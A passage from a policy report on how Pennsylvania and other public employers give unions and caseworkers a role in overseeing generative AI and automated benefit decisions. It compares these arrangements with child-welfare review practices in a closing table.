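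A Generative AI Governing Board, not the joint group, guides the state's AI programme, and the Office of Administration manages the tools. North Penn Now's *Gov. Shapiro Creates AI Governing Board* describes the board's members as senior officials and experts. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*, the joint group includes employees represented by Local 668 and managers from the Department of Human Services, which administers benefits. Staff in 35 agencies now use the tools, so most of those agencies have no managers in the group. Local 668 represents only about one in eight of the state's nearly 80,000 employees.

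The group's members know what caseworkers experience and have a channel for passing it on. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has 'real promise'* (2025) reported that the group would collect employees' feedback and stay in contact with the state's director of emerging technologies. In its first year, the group discussed how AI could help caseworkers. The state says it used this input when it changed COMPASS, its online benefits portal, to speed up applications and reduce errors in food assistance.

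The two sides describe the group's authority differently. The state says the group gives employees "a greater voice" and will continue evaluating uses of AI. Michelle Miller and Cynthia Conti-Cook, who advised the union, call it a worker board that will "oversee implementation" (*Bargaining Victory*, 2025). Neither the state's account of the first year nor the advisers' summary mentions a power to change or block a use, or a right to see error rates, logs or supplier contracts. The advisers were announcing a success and listed its main gains, so they would probably have mentioned a veto. The side letter is the binding text, and any dispute would depend on its wording. Judging by the public accounts, though, the group can advise and object, but the administration decides.

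Individual employees have a clearer right to depart from what the software produces. The agreement requires that "human workers oversee, review, and guide generative AI tool outputs", and Miller and Conti-Cook stress that this applies at every step, not only at the end. State policy also bars staff from entering personal or confidential information. Staff now mostly use the tools for tasks such as drafting and summarising, so the clause has not yet been needed to protect a claimant whose benefit a system proposes to end.

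Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer whether the people in the loop have enough training to spot subtle errors. She also doubts that any politician would enjoy announcing that an AI project had failed and must be rolled back. If she is right, a body that can only advise has the least influence when a project has failed and needs to be stopped.

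Most of the evidence on results comes from the state itself. The 175 employees in the pilot reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of a working day, and 85 per cent described the experience as positive. The Pennsylvania Office of Administration (2025) coordinated the pilot, and a state design team collected and analysed the feedback, so no outsider checked the employees' estimates of the time they saved.

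The Department of Human Services also uses AI to warn clients about blurred or irrelevant documents. It has scanned nearly 400,000 documents since October 2025 and flagged about 30 per cent, but the state does not report how many of the warnings were right. A client who receives a wrong warning may photograph a payslip again needlessly. The union's caseworkers would hear about such errors early, and the joint group could reasonably start by asking the state how many warnings were right.

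Other public employers give unions different rights, mostly before a system is introduced. The *Directive on Implementation of New Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Represented Employees*, from Washington State's Office of Financial Management, aims to give unions ample time to review any use that would significantly change their members' wages, hours or working conditions. *AI in the Workplace* (2025), a management proposal from the Oregon Department of Administrative Services, offered to reopen the contract with another SEIU local for 60 days of bargaining over AI.

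Draft contract language published by the City of San José would require 180 days' notice before the city asks suppliers for bids. In a later exchange with three employee associations, San José's *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026) cited the uses that the city's AI policy already prohibits, including fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety without meaningful oversight.

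Notice before purchase leaves time to change the contract, but a trigger such as Washington's depends on harm to employees. If software wrongly ended benefits but left staff hours and pay unchanged, the union might have no formal grounds to demand a review, even though its members would be the first to see the damage. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* advises unions to seek a role in governing AI even where they cannot stop an employer from adopting it. Pennsylvania's group fits that advice. Its agreement has no end date, so it will not lapse when the current governor leaves, though Catanese said the protections are not "fully guaranteed forever".

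### What automated decisions could borrow

The deep review is the most useful of these practices for an agency with automated decisions, because the reviewers talk to the person concerned. Anybody who telephoned the woman in the rent benefit case would have heard about the back pay within minutes. Staff time limits how often an agency can do deep reviews. If two reviewers spend two days on each case, 24 cases take 96 working days, nearly half of one person's year. Reading 400 accepted files at half an hour each would take about 27 working days.

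The designers of the Utah reviews wanted enough cases for any systemic problem to appear in at least one, not a precise estimate of error rates. Whether 24 are enough depends on which cases the agency samples from. If back pay affects 90 of 30,000 reassessments over three months, a random sample of 24 has only about a 7 per cent chance of including one of them. If the agency samples only the 600 cases in which the software proposed to end a benefit, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. One case may then be enough, because an analyst can search the database for others like it, whereas a poor plan for a family usually has causes of its own.

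The caseworker's freedom to design services suits decisions around a benefit that have no single correct answer, such as a repayment plan for someone who was overpaid or extra help during a family crisis, but not the calculation of the benefit itself.

The other ingredients are harder to copy. A court oversaw the child welfare reforms for well over a decade, with an independent monitor and published targets, and agencies that met the targets could be released from oversight. Officials therefore had a strong reason to keep listening to reviewers. An agency that nobody has sued needs some other outside body, such as an audit office or a parliamentary committee, to ask for the results on a fixed date. A union can help, but it bargains for its members and does not represent claimants.

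Utah also spent heavily on staff before its scores rose. Its first four years suggest that money alone did not produce the improvement, but the later reviews might have achieved little if caseworkers had still been overwhelmed. Alabama brought in about a seventh of its counties each year and gave the first ones extra posts, money and advice. A benefits agency could introduce new software the same way, starting with offices that volunteer and have the staff to check it. It would also need to test the software in an ordinary office before extending it.

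| | Chicago | Alabama and Utah | Boston and Portland | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | School councils; officers and residents on each beat | Caseworker and family team; a court approves removals | City staff, with better data; no documented new authority | Governing Board and Office of Administration |
| Who may depart from the rule or system | Local groups choose their own methods within the law | Caseworker, with a documented reason | Not described for either city | Employees, who review and correct AI output |
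| Who reviews | City and school administration | Pairs of reviewers, including outsiders, on a deep sample | Supervisors, in principle | Employees check output; the joint group evaluates uses |
| Who can change it | Each group its own plan; legislature and city the framework | State agency, after reviews; the court, while the decree lasted | City government, after pilots | The administration; no veto for the joint group in public accounts |
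| Known results | Good attendance in poor areas; citywide effects hard to isolate | Much better casework scores; long-term effects on children unknown | No measured results given | Self-reported time savings; quality of decisions unmeasured |
| What transfers to automated decisions | Public priorities for repairs, and written plans | Deep reviews with interviews, documented exceptions, phased introduction | Records at the moment of decision; pilots of reversible changes | A standing place for staff, and human review at every step |
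| What it depended on | Small areas and city support | Court supervision, money and staff | Rules that the city controls and can easily reverse | A willing governor and an organised workforce |
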